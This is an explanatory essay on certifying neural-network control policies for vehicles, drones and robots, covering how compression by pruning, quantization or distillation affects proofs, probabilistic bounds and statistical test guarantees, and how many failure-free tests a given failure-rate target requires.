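# Certifying neural-network policies for safety-critical use, before and after compression

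## Neural-network policies, compression and certification

A policy is a rule that maps what a machine observes to the action it takes next. A neural-network policy computes that action with a neural network, a chain of simple arithmetic steps whose constants are learned in training rather than set by an engineer. *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) cites learned policies that move robot arms, fly small drones and control the plasma in a fusion experiment. Other groups train policies to drive.

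The computers inside such machines are often small, so engineers tend to compress a policy before installing it. The machine then runs a different network from the one they trained. The policy before compression is called the reference policy, and the smaller or lower-precision version is called the compressed policy. Where a failure could injure someone, an authority or an independent assessor may want evidence before the machine goes into use. Certification is the formal acceptance that the required evidence exists, but evidence about the reference policy does not automatically apply to the compressed one.

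### A vehicle that must stop at a line

Take a vehicle approaching a stop line. Its policy receives two numbers, the distance d to the line in metres and the speed v in metres per second. It returns one number, the acceleration a in metres per second squared, and a negative value means braking. A very small network for this task has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂:

h₁ = max(0, 1.27v − 0.634d + 0.634)

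h₂ = max(0, −1.27v + 0.634d − 0.634)

a = −2h₁ + 0.1h₂

The weights are the constants that multiply the inputs and the units, and the biases are the constants that stand alone, 0.634 and −0.634. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces a negative number with zero, so at most one of these two units is active at a time. h₁ is active when the vehicle is moving too fast for the distance left, and h₂ is active when it has room to speed up. At 11 metres and 6 metres per second, h₁ is 1.28, h₂ is 0 and the vehicle brakes at 2.56 m/s².

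Bigger networks repeat the same pattern. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) writes each layer as a matrix of weights times the previous layer's values, plus a list of biases, with the ReLU applied to the result. Numbers pass only from input to output, which makes the network feed-forward. The driving policy in *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) has 29 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and two outputs, and uses a smooth curve in place of the ReLU. It has 73,986 weights and biases, too many for anyone to read the way one can read the three lines above.

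A tenth of a second after the first braking command, the vehicle is at about 10.41 metres and 5.74 metres per second. The network receives these inputs and commands slightly harder braking, at 2.65 m/s². In this closed-loop operation, each action changes the next observation, so errors can build up or shrink. For example, if the brakes slow the vehicle less than expected, it is moving slightly faster at the next step, so h₁ grows and the policy commands harder braking. If the vehicle starts with enough room, this policy stops it 1 metre short of the line.

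That kind of self-correction is not reliable in general. As Irfan and colleagues point out, a small change in one action can put a vehicle on a different trajectory, and a compressed policy may closely match each of the original's actions but still lose a behaviour such as stopping at a line or setting off again.

### Why engineers compress policies

Response time is often the tightest limit. According to Kresse and Lampert, a driving system must usually act within 100 milliseconds of sensing, even at modest speeds, and the inner control loop of a robot arm or quadcopter must usually do so within a few milliseconds. The network gets only part of that time because the sensors and motors also take time.

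A faster computer would help, but it draws more power. A high-end data-centre processor can use 700 watts, while the smallest drones run on a few watts or less in total. Irfan and colleagues note that in cars, the cost of the vehicle limits memory, power and heat. Training normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021) report in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* that a network in operation uses most of its energy multiplying and adding such numbers and moving them to and from memory. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts storage by a factor of 4 and the computation for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16. Storage for the driving policy's 73,986 numbers would fall from about 296 kilobytes to 74.

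Small policies can also be trained directly rather than compressed from larger ones. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) trained networks that needed 0.5 to 7.5 kilobytes and at most 259 microseconds per action on an ordinary microcontroller. Their tasks were balancing a pole on a cart and flying a quadrotor, with states described by four and twelve numbers respectively. It is unclear whether the approach extends to policies with richer inputs. Standard training methods also work more reliably on networks larger than the task requires, which is a large part of why policies end up large enough to compress.

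### Pruning, quantization and distillation

Pruning removes weights or whole units from a network. Removing scattered single weights does not by itself save computation, but removing whole units leaves a smaller network that runs faster on ordinary hardware. To choose which units to remove, Irfan and colleagues score each one by the size of its incoming and outgoing weights, plus its bias, and remove those with the lowest scores.

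This rule removes h₂ from the stopping vehicle's policy because h₂ has an outgoing weight of 0.1, compared with 2 for h₁, while their incoming weights and biases are the same size. The pruned policy brakes exactly as before. However, if the vehicle is stationary 20 metres short of the line, h₁ is zero, so the commanded acceleration is zero and the vehicle stays there. An engineer who compared the two networks only on recordings of braking would find no difference.

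Quantization stores and computes a network's numbers with fewer bits. The usual method, set out in *OneComp* (Ichikawa, Kimura and colleagues, 2026), replaces each number with the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. For weights spread around zero, an 8-bit grid runs from −127 to 127, and the spacing s is the largest weight divided by 127. In the hidden layer of the stopping network, the largest weight is 1.27, so s is 0.01. The distance weight of 0.634 is 63.4 grid steps, which rounds to 63, so the installed network multiplies the distance by 0.63.

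The error is 0.004, within the limit of half a step (0.005) for any value in the grid's range. Its effect on the action depends on the values it is multiplied by. At 11 metres it adds 0.004 × 11 × 2 = 0.088 m/s² of braking. If the bias keeps its full precision, as is normal practice, the vehicle stops about 6 millimetres further back than before.

The same procedure causes larger errors with fewer bits. On a 4-bit grid, the distance weight becomes 0.544, and the vehicle at 11 metres brakes at 4.5 m/s² instead of 2.6 m/s². On a 2-bit grid, the only available values are −1.27, 0 and 1.27, so the original weight of 0.634 rounds to 0. The output then no longer depends on distance, and the vehicle brakes at every distance.

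The half-step limit does not hold for values beyond the end of the grid. Such a value is replaced by the end value, and this clipping error can be much larger than half a step. Engineers can rule out clipping of weights by setting the grid to cover the largest one. Clipping is harder to rule out for the values that pass between layers, because they depend on the input and engineers commonly set their grid from a sample of data. An unusual speed or distance, absent from that sample, could produce a value outside the grid.

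Post-training quantization rounds a network after it has been trained. Quantization-aware training applies the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. Nagel and colleagues find post-training quantization sufficient in most cases at 8 bits and recommend quantization-aware training for lower precision. Kresse and Lampert used quantization-aware training on five simulated movement tasks and matched full-precision policies with 2 or 3 bits per weight. Here, a match means that the average reward, the score the policy is trained to increase, was within one standard deviation of the full-precision average. They did not test physical machines, and they say that safety needs attention beyond expected reward.

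Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey of learned control in physics, notes that the engineer can choose the student's size freely, whereas the hardware's arithmetic constrains quantization. The survey also describes the student as inheriting the teacher's behaviour, which is perhaps too generous, because the student learns from examples of what the teacher does in particular situations. If none of the examples shows a vehicle setting off from a stop line, nothing in the procedure ensures that the student will do so.

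### Verification, validation and certification

These three words are easy to confuse, partly because different fields use them differently. The US standards institute NIST follows the quality standard ISO 9000 in defining verification as confirmation, through objective evidence, that a system fulfils specified requirements. Under NIST's entry for *validation*, the evidence must instead show that the system fulfils the requirements of a specific intended use. The systems-engineering reference SEBoK describes verification as checking whether the engineers built the system right, in *Verification (glossary)*, and validation as checking whether they built the right system, in *Validation (glossary)*.

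Suppose the vehicle is required to stop between 0 and 2 metres before the line. Verification means showing that it does, by a proof or by a test with a stated confidence. Validation means checking whether this is the right requirement for the road. A vehicle that meets the requirement may still be unfit for a junction where snow covers the line or pedestrians cross in front of the vehicle.

In certification, an authority or assessor formally accepts that the applicant has supplied the required evidence. The requirements differ between aviation, driving and robotics. A mathematical result can form part of the evidence but cannot replace the decision to accept it. In the research literature, however, "certification" often refers to the calculation alone. Li and colleagues, for example, call their method a certification framework, although no authority takes part in it.

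### Three kinds of guarantee

A guarantee is a statement about behaviour that holds under listed assumptions. The strongest kind is a proof for every input in a stated set. The stopping network is small enough for a proof by hand. Rounding the distance weight to 0.63 changes the sum inside each unit by 0.004d. Since at most one unit is active at a time and the larger output weight is 2, the acceleration changes by at most twice that amount. For all distances up to 50 metres, and at any speed, the two networks therefore differ by no more than 2 × 0.004 × 50 = 0.4 m/s². With f for the reference network, f′ for the compressed one and X for the set of inputs, the statement has the form that Li and colleagues give:

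|f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ η for every x in X

Here η, the output tolerance, is 0.4.

The proof applies only if X contains every input the machine will receive and the installed program performs the same arithmetic as the proof. It covers only outputs. Proving that the vehicle stops also requires a model of how it responds to its brakes, and if that model is inaccurate on a wet road, the conclusion may be wrong there.

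A weaker statement gives the probability that the tolerance holds under a known distribution of inputs. Li and colleagues argue that a proof for every input is often too strict, since a single violation makes it fail, however rare the input. Such a proof also cannot distinguish a compressed network that deviates on 0.5% of inputs from one that deviates on 10%. Their alternative requires the tolerance to hold for at least a share γ of the inputs. (They call γ a confidence level, but it does not measure confidence in a test.) In the example, a tolerance of 0.3 m/s² holds for all distances up to 37.5 metres. If every distance from 0 to 50 metres is equally likely, it therefore holds for at least 75% of inputs.

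The share depends heavily on the assumed distribution of readings. It would be 100% for a vehicle moving slowly through a car park with every reading under 10 metres, but if every reading lay beyond 40 metres, the calculation would guarantee nothing. In a closed loop, the policy also partly shapes this distribution, because each action determines what the vehicle observes next. Moreover, the share describes individual readings rather than whole journeys. If 0.5% of readings exceed the tolerance, independently of one another, an approach with 100 readings has about a 39% chance of containing at least one such reading. The effect of the error depends on whether the loop corrects or amplifies it, which the share does not measure.

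The remaining kind is a confidence statement from sampled tests. The engineer draws scenarios at random, runs the policy in each and counts the failures. The result is a claim that, with confidence 1 − δ, the failure probability is at most p. A bad policy can pass a finite test by luck, and δ is the largest chance that the test wrongly supports the claim. Cao and colleagues set both p and δ to 1%. Each of their scenarios combined a starting state, drawn uniformly from a defined region, with a random sequence of disturbances. They counted any breach of a safety limit, or a score below a stated minimum, as a failure.

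Such a test requires no analysis of the network's interior, so it is practical for networks too large for a proof. It assumes that the test scenarios come from the same distribution as the scenarios in use and, where the tests run in simulation, that the simulator behaves like the machine. The second assumption can fail badly. One of the quadrotor designs that passed the simulated test of Cao and colleagues crashed in real flight, which they attribute to a mismatch between the aircraft and the model behind part of the controller.

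All three kinds apply to a particular network, and compression produces a different one. Cao and colleagues conclude that compressing a policy after training inherently invalidates the properties established for the original. This seems right about the evidence, which does not transfer automatically, but too strong about the behaviour, since the compressed policy may still have those properties. If the proof for the stopping vehicle had allowed for braking errors of up to 0.4 m/s², it would still cover the 8-bit version, because the hand calculation above bounds the difference at that figure. Without such a margin, or without a bound on the difference, the engineer has to start again with the compressed network. Before a compressed policy goes into use, engineers therefore need to establish what can be guaranteed for the reference policy and how much of that guarantee survives compression.

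## Why a trained policy comes without a performance guarantee

Training raises a policy's average score on a sample of situations, but does not by itself produce a guarantee. It does not ensure that the network meets its requirements or determine what the network does outside the sample. In a closed loop, one wrong action can also lead to others. A good average in tests therefore does not limit how badly the policy can do in the worst case.

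*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), on aircraft collision avoidance, argues that good results in randomly sampled simulations do not guarantee safe actions in every scenario. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues use driving as their example because the harm from a single mistake can outweigh the benefits of normal operation. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) warns that policies from deep reinforcement learning can fail catastrophically in unfamiliar surroundings. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) cites accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot and Waymo's cars, although such accidents do not show that a policy network caused them. The reasoning does not depend on the kind of machine, so it applies equally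 to a robot in an operating theatre or a warehouse.

### From average reward to the worst case

In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, usually in a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the expected reward

J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Engineers can include a penalty for failures, but other rewards can still outweigh it. Suppose a faster approach to the stop line adds one point and an overrun subtracts 1,000. A policy that takes the faster approach and overruns once in 2,000 approaches gains one point per approach and loses half a point on average, so training favours it.

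A larger penalty for violating a constraint helps, but it does not guarantee that a policy meets the constraint, as *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) points out. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained simulated quadrotors to follow a vertical loop while staying below a 3-metre ceiling that the loop crossed. With a low penalty for crossing the ceiling, 47.3% of flights stayed below it, compared with 99.9% with a high penalty. In a simpler lane-keeping task, the high penalty led to no violations in 10,000 runs. That is good evidence about similar runs, but the training does not prove that the next run will be safe.

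The weights also do not correspond to written requirements. In a hand-written program for the stopping vehicle, an engineer could point to the line of code that keeps the vehicle behind the stop line. No single weight in the network has that function, and the weight 0.634, for example, affects the action at almost every distance and speed.

Training also leaves behaviour outside the sample open. Suppose the vehicle never exceeded 15 metres per second in training, and the network had a third hidden unit:

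h₃ = max(0, v − 15)

a = −2h₁ + 0.1h₂ + 3h₃

At every speed in the training data, h₃ is zero, so the two networks earn the same reward and training does not favour either one. But at 17 m/s and 32 metres from the line, the original network brakes at 3.9 m/s² while the new one accelerates at 2.1 m/s². A network with a few more units could deviate in the same way between two training samples.

The effect of such a deviation depends on the closed loop. If a policy adds an error of size ε at each step and the loop multiplies the existing error by 0.9, the total never exceeds 10ε. With a factor of 1.1, the total passes 1,000ε within 50 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a policy trained to imitate an expert can suffer this exponential growth even in systems that look harmless. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from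 recorded data can rule out such growth. The growth does not occur when the expert's recordings cover the possible situations widely enough. These results matter for compression because distillation is a form of imitation.

Rare failures barely affect a policy's average performance. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stand. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in every 110,000 episodes. A test of 1,000 episodes would almost certainly have shown no falls.

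### What older methods guarantee

Sprague and Ögren (2018) observe in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees* that guarantees are easier to find for controllers that engineers design by hand from a model of the machine. The standard tool is a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If V falls along every path the machine can take, the machine approaches the target.

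Suppose a vehicle has to hold a set speed. Let e be its speed minus the set speed, and let the controller command an acceleration of u = −0.5e. The engine and brakes deliver between 80% and 120% of the command, so e changes at the rate βu, with β between 0.8 and 1.2. Take V = e². Its rate of change is

V̇ = 2e × βu = −βe² ≤ −0.8V

V therefore shrinks at least as fast as exp(−0.8t), and the error at least as fast as exp(−0.4t). An error of 2 metres per second falls to 0.27 or less within five seconds. These bounds hold for any starting error and any pattern of β within the range, including untested patterns.

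The guarantee holds only under the proof's assumptions. On ice, where the brakes might deliver a tenth of the command, the same reduction would take eight times the proven limit. The proof also assumes that the controller reacts continuously. Under that assumption, the rule u = −25e satisfies the proof, since V falls even faster. But if the computer updates the command only every tenth of a second and β is 1, an error of 1 metre per second becomes −1.5 at the next update, then 2.25, and keeps growing in size.

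Dynamic programming finds the best policy rather than merely a stable one, but again only for a model. It calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it:

J*(x) = max over u of [r(x, u) + γJ*(F(x, u))]

F(x, u) is the next state that the model predicts, and J*(x) is the highest total reward available from state x. If F describes a dry road, the policy is optimal for a dry road and may be poor on a wet one. The method also needs a table of states. The stopping vehicle's state has two numbers, so allowing 100 values for each gives 10,000 states. The quadrotor in the experiments of Yun and colleagues has ten numbers in its state, which would give 10²⁰ states.

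*Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization* (Chen and Dang, 2026) proves a comparable result for networks. As the network and the training sample grow, the best score obtainable on the sample converges in probability to the true optimum. However, the result assumes that the state stays within fixed bounds, and it concerns an average or risk-adjusted score rather than the worst case. It also applies to the best possible weights, which training may not find, and it does not establish how far a particular network is from the optimum. The paper's test problem is withdrawing money from a pension fund, where good outcomes in some simulated futures can offset a poor outcome in another. Such a trade-off is harder to accept when the poor outcome is a collision.

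### Networks with a guarantee built in

The main reply to the argument is to build a network whose guarantee holds for any weights. *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies* (Donti, Roderick and colleagues, 2020) keeps the Lyapunov function and replaces the linear controller with a network.

In the speed example, when e is positive, the proof works for any command u ≤ −0.5e. A network can choose freely within that range. If its output falls outside, a final step called a projection layer replaces it with the nearest permitted value. At an error of 2 metres per second, a command of −1.8 passes unchanged and a command of −0.3 becomes −1. In general, the permitted actions in state x are

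C(x) = {u : V̇(x) ≤ −αV(x) for every disturbance within the assumed bounds}

where α is the required rate of decrease. Donti and colleagues obtain V by first designing a robust linear controller, one built to withstand those disturbances. That controller's own action always belongs to C(x), so the layer always has something to choose. They also train the network through the layer, so the weights adapt to its corrections.

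They compared policies in simulation, under ordinary conditions and under disturbances chosen to do the most damage within the bounds. Two of their tasks were stabilizing a quadrotor and a microgrid, a small local electricity grid. The table gives the loss on these two tasks, where lower is better. Both neural networks learned by the same reinforcement-learning method.

| Policy | Quadrotor, ordinary | Quadrotor, worst case | Microgrid, ordinary | Microgrid, worst case |
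|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard linear controller | 5.4 | unstable | 4.59 | unstable |
| Robust linear controller | 13.8 | 64.8 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Network without the layer | 7.7 | 137.6 | 0.61 | unstable |
| Network with the layer | 8.3 | 26.5 | 0.61 | 8.91 |

The network with the layer stayed stable throughout and outperformed the robust linear controller under ordinary conditions. But stability did not ensure good performance, since in the worst case on the microgrid the network's loss was nine times the linear controller's.

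A function like V that works over a large region is hard to find for machines with many state variables. Yun and colleagues need a proof only for a small region around a steady state, where a simple controller can hold the machine indefinitely. They train a backup policy to steer the machine back to this region. At each step, the projection layer simulates the backup from the current state and permits only actions after which the backup can still return the machine to the region. The backup policy needs no proof because the layer checks its simulated path each time.

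With this layer, all 10,000 quadrotor flights stayed below the ceiling. When Yun and colleagues removed the layer after training, no flight stayed below it, which suggests that the network had come to rely on the layer. Adding the layer only after training also kept every flight safe, but the quadrotor followed its path 41–45% less accurately. Training the main policy took almost 13 hours on a data-centre processor, and each decision took 0.62 milliseconds. The guarantee requires an accurate model without random disturbances, and Yun and colleagues have not tested the method on a physical machine.

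Other layers are small enough for a microcontroller. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained to fly a simulated drone through mazes. A planner covers the route with overlapping regions of free space, and the accelerations that keep the drone in its current region form an ellipse. The layer starts at the centre of the ellipse and moves towards the network's output in ten steps without leaving it. The policy and layer together take up about 36 kilobytes of program memory. Findeisen and colleagues have not yet measured whether the two run fast enough on a drone's own computer.

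In another test, the network was untrained, and every flight without the layer hit a wall. Adding the layer prevented all the collisions, but no flight reached its goal. The layer guarantees only that the drone avoids walls, and only if the drone moves as the model predicts. In simulated gusts, some flights left their region even though every acceleration was permitted.

Another approach is to change the network so that a proof becomes easier. Common proof methods replace each unit's activation curve with loose upper and lower bounds, which can weaken the guarantee. *Rational Neural Network Controllers* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2023) instead replaces tanh with φ(x) = 4x/(x² + 4). This function satisfies the polynomial equation φ(x² + 4) − 4x = 0 exactly, so a polynomial-based proof can use it without approximation. The two curves are close for small inputs, but φ falls back towards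 zero when x exceeds 2, while tanh levels off at 1. Proof methods of this kind also become impractical for large networks. *LMI-Net* (Tang, Goertzen and Azizan, 2026) uses a projection layer to make a network's output satisfy the matrix conditions that a stability proof needs, so the network can help produce the proof as well as the controller.

All of these methods depend on someone having written down the right constraint, and most need a model of the machine. A layer also needs at least one permitted action in every state. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (2026) assumes this, and also that the constraints vary continuously. A projection can put sharp corners in the relation between state and action, as *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (2025) notes. Policies that work from camera images are harder to constrain, because the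 layer needs to know the machine's actual state. Yun and colleagues leave constraints based on perception to future work.

A projection layer's guarantee holds for any weights in the network before the layer, so pruning or rounding those weights cannot void it. The layer itself must still compute the right limit. If rounding changed the 0.5 in the speed example to 0.48, the vehicle might no longer slow down at the proven rate. The compressed network could also perform much worse, since the layer enforces only the constraint.

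### Hard to interpret and unproven

Being hard to interpret and lacking a proof of performance are separate problems for a policy. People often conflate them when they shorten the argument to the claim that neural networks are black boxes.

A policy can be easy to interpret and still be unstable. The rule u = −25e is easy to read, but it is unstable when updated every tenth of a second. The standard linear controller in the experiments of Donti and colleagues is a table of multipliers, yet it became unstable under worst-case disturbances in all five of their main tasks. Their network with the projection layer has a proof of stability, though it is no easier to interpret than the one without it.

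Guarantees from sampled tests do not depend on interpretability either. *CORE-RL* (2026) runs a policy repeatedly and applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over independent runs is likely to be from the true average. For scores between 0 and 1, the true average is at least

m − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

with confidence 1 − δ, where m is the average over n runs. An average of 0.95 over 1,000 runs would support a claim of at least 0.90 with 99% confidence. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) derives bounds on how deep policies perform beyond the data used to check them. Such bounds still concern averages, so they do not remove the worst-case problem.

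Interpretability can help someone construct a proof, but it does not replace one. An engineer who understands a policy can also find the cause of a failure faster and may notice that a requirement is missing.

A trained policy therefore has no guarantee by default, but a guarantee is sometimes possible. Donti and colleagues and Yun and colleagues prove properties of networks that nobody can interpret. High average reward is not a guarantee, so anyone who claims one for a policy should be able to name the proof, test or layer that supplies it and list the assumptions behind it.

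## Choosing the failure rate, and how far testing can show it

A requirement such as "the vehicle stops before the line" needs a limit on how often the vehicle may fail. The limit depends on how much harm a failure causes and how often the vehicle has the chance to fail. Testing can show that a policy meets the limit only if the limit is not too low. A few hundred tests are enough for a failure rate of 1%, but the rates expected in aviation would take billions of hours of testing.

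### From harm to a failure rate

Suppose a company runs 1,000 of the stopping vehicles, and each approaches a line 200 times a day. Together they make N = 73 million approaches a year. The company and its assessor accept H = 0.1 injuries a year from overruns, or one every ten years. They estimate that a share q = 1% of overruns would injure someone. The tolerable failure probability per approach is then

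p = H / (Nq) = 0.1 / (73,000,000 × 0.01) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁷

This is roughly one overrun in seven million approaches. If the harm were a dented bumper and the company accepted 100 a year, p could be a thousand times higher.

The allowed failure rate per approach could be a thousand times higher if the company had one vehicle instead of 1,000. But a pedestrian would then face a thousand times the risk from each approach, which may be unacceptable however rarely the vehicle runs. Targets per hour or per mile avoid this problem because they do not depend on fleet size.

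In civil aviation, the usual target for a catastrophic failure, one that would probably destroy the aircraft, is one per billion flight hours. For life-critical systems in general, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours.

Human drivers are a natural benchmark for driving policies. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) gives the US rates for 2013 as 190 reported crashes, 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. These are observed rates rather than official targets, and a regulator could reasonably ask for lower ones.

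Meeting a numerical target may not be enough either, because some safety regimes require risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. Under these regimes, a developer must also make any further improvement that is worth its cost. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability is important for showing that this requirement is met. He thinks such measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in all of them.

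### How many tests a target requires

A policy with failure probability p passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A worse policy is even less likely to pass them all. To keep the chance of wrongly accepting a policy at or below δ, the engineer needs (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≤ ln δ, and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative, reverses the inequality:

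n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

With p and δ both at 1%, the values Cao and colleagues chose, the result is 458.2, so the test needs 459 runs without a failure. For small p, n is close to ln(1/δ)/p, which is about 3/p at 95% confidence. Halving p therefore doubles the number of runs, whereas raising the confidence from 95% to 99% increases it by only about half.

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once per billion hours, on average, takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That is 342,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 342 years for a fleet of 1,000.

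The formula can also be turned round to find what a completed test supports. If a robot succeeds in eight demonstrations out of eight, the largest failure probability consistent with the result at 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

Eight successes out of eight support a claim of only about 69% reliability. Claiming 90% would require 29 successes in a row, and claiming 99% would require 299.

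The confidence level describes the test, not the policy. If a developer submits 1,000 policies that each fail 1% of the time, about ten will pass the 459-run test, even though none is better than the limit. The test can also reject a good policy. One that fails 0.1% of the time is ten times better than required, but it has a 37% chance of failing at least once in 459 runs.

A longer test can allow for some failures. *CORE-RL* lists the runs needed to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%: 45 with no failures, 77 with one, 184 with five and 1,202 with fifty. The engineer must choose the number of runs in advance. Suppose they plan 45 runs, see one failure and extend the test to 77. A policy that fails exactly 5% of the time then has a 14.5% chance of passing instead of 10%.

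### Life testing of ultra-reliable software

Butler and Finelli considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, ten times stricter than the aviation figure. In life testing, engineers run copies of a system under real operating conditions and record when they fail. One copy of this system would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With ten copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114,000 years on average. Such systems are so expensive that engineers can rarely test more than ten copies.

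Engineers could instead fix each fault as it appears and use the improvement so far to predict the failure rate of the final version. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. A controller that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the target. If the trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. For the other programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

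Redundancy is another way to reduce the testing needed, but only if the redundant programs can be assumed to fail independently. When three separately written programs vote on each output, the system fails only if at least two fail together. If each fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, the system fails about three times in 10¹² executions. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, run on a million inputs, failed together much more often than independence would predict. Without independence, showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing the same failure rate for a single program. A compressed policy would probably be a particularly poor backup for its reference policy, because it is made from that policy and is likely to share its mistakes.

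Faster testing helps in some cases. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day could be tested to their target in 1.3 years if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. They reject this approach for flight control, where inputs arrive at least ten times a second. Modern simulation weakens that objection. A simulator running 1,000 times faster than real time on each of 1,000 processors would cover 3 billion hours in about four months. However, the result would apply to the simulator. To support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, the simulator would have to reproduce events that rare, including those nobody has yet seen.

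Butler and Finelli conclude that developers must either accept a more moderate reliability requirement or stop trying to demonstrate it by experiment. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that one can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability. Under both conclusions, a program may be ultra-reliable, but testing alone cannot show that it is.

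### How many miles for a fatality rate

Kalra and Paddock apply the same formula to road deaths. An autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it causes at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 vehicles, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Failure-free testing needed |
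|---|---|
| At most 10% of runs fail | 29 runs |
| At most 1% of runs fail | 299 runs |
| At most 190 crashes per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| At most 77 injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| At most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours |

The 275 million miles are a minimum, because even a good fleet will probably have some fatal crashes. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have three deaths on average over that distance. One twice as safe would have only a 22% chance of completing it without a death.

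The distances are much longer when the test allows for deaths. Kalra and Paddock find that estimating a fatality rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, enough for about 96 deaths. A fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer. If it were only 5% safer, it would have to drive 215 billion miles. The human rate used as the benchmark also changes over time, and fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

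Fleets have since driven distances that seemed a long way off in 2016. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) reports that the company's taxis passed one million miles without a human driver in January 2023. By the end of 2025, Waymo had reached 170.7 million, about 62% of the failure-free minimum. These miles test a single policy only if the software stays the same throughout. They also accumulate after the vehicles enter service, so they cannot be evidence for the decision to deploy the vehicles.

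Kalra and Paddock therefore recommend adding other evidence, including simulation, tests of selected scenarios and closely watched pilot schemes. They also recommend rules that regulators revise as the evidence grows, but still expect some uncertainty to remain. After Uber's self-driving group asked for help in 2017, RAND worked on a broader framework for measuring the safety of automated vehicles.

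### Certificates for a policy's failures and score

*CORE-RL* proposes an acceptance test for a buyer who cannot look inside a policy. The buyer runs the policy through complete episodes in a simulator, sending it observations and receiving its actions. An episode counts as a failure if the policy does not complete its task or if its safety violations total more than a stated budget. Because the test checks both conditions, a policy cannot appear safe by stopping early or successful by ignoring the safety limits.

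The experiments used three simulated tasks. In one, a four-legged robot had to obey a speed limit. In the other two, a point-shaped robot and a car had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. For each task, the researchers trained four policies, using each of two common algorithms with and without a penalty for safety violations. They ran 10,000 episodes per policy in each test condition and required a failure probability of at most 5% at 90% confidence.

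Only two of the 12 policies passed without added noise. One walking policy completed its task in 98.5% of episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8%. The best walking policy failed in 0.8% of episodes, with an upper limit of 1.0%. The best car policy failed in 4.6% of episodes but was rejected because its upper limit was 5.1%.

The definition of failure matters as much as the statistics. In tests with small disturbances, the average upper limit on the best point-robot policy's failure rate was 3.3% with a safety budget of 100 and 47.5% with a budget of 25.

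*CORE-RL* also reports the Hoeffding lower bound on each policy's average score. For scores between a and b, rather than 0 and 1, the bound is

m − (b − a)√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where m is again the average over n runs. The formula requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed within the range, but the bound can be very loose if the range is wide. One point-robot policy had an average score of 26.45 and a lower bound of −273.54. The gap of 300 implies that the range was about 20,000. Reducing the gap to one point would take some 900 million episodes. For the best walking policy, which averaged 2,881, the same gap left a more useful bound of 2,581.

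This bound applies only to the average reward, so the paper is wrong to describe it as the minimum reward that a policy would receive. The limit on the failure probability is more useful for safety.

### When a passed test misleads

A certificate applies only to the distribution of situations in the test. The best point-robot policy failed in 2.9% of episodes without noise, but in 38.9% with moderate random noise added to its observations. The same level of noise on its actions made almost no difference, so a test that covered only imprecise motors would have missed the problem. *CORE-RL* tests a grid of noise levels and marks those at which the policy passes as its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work. This domain covers only the kinds of disturbance included in the test.

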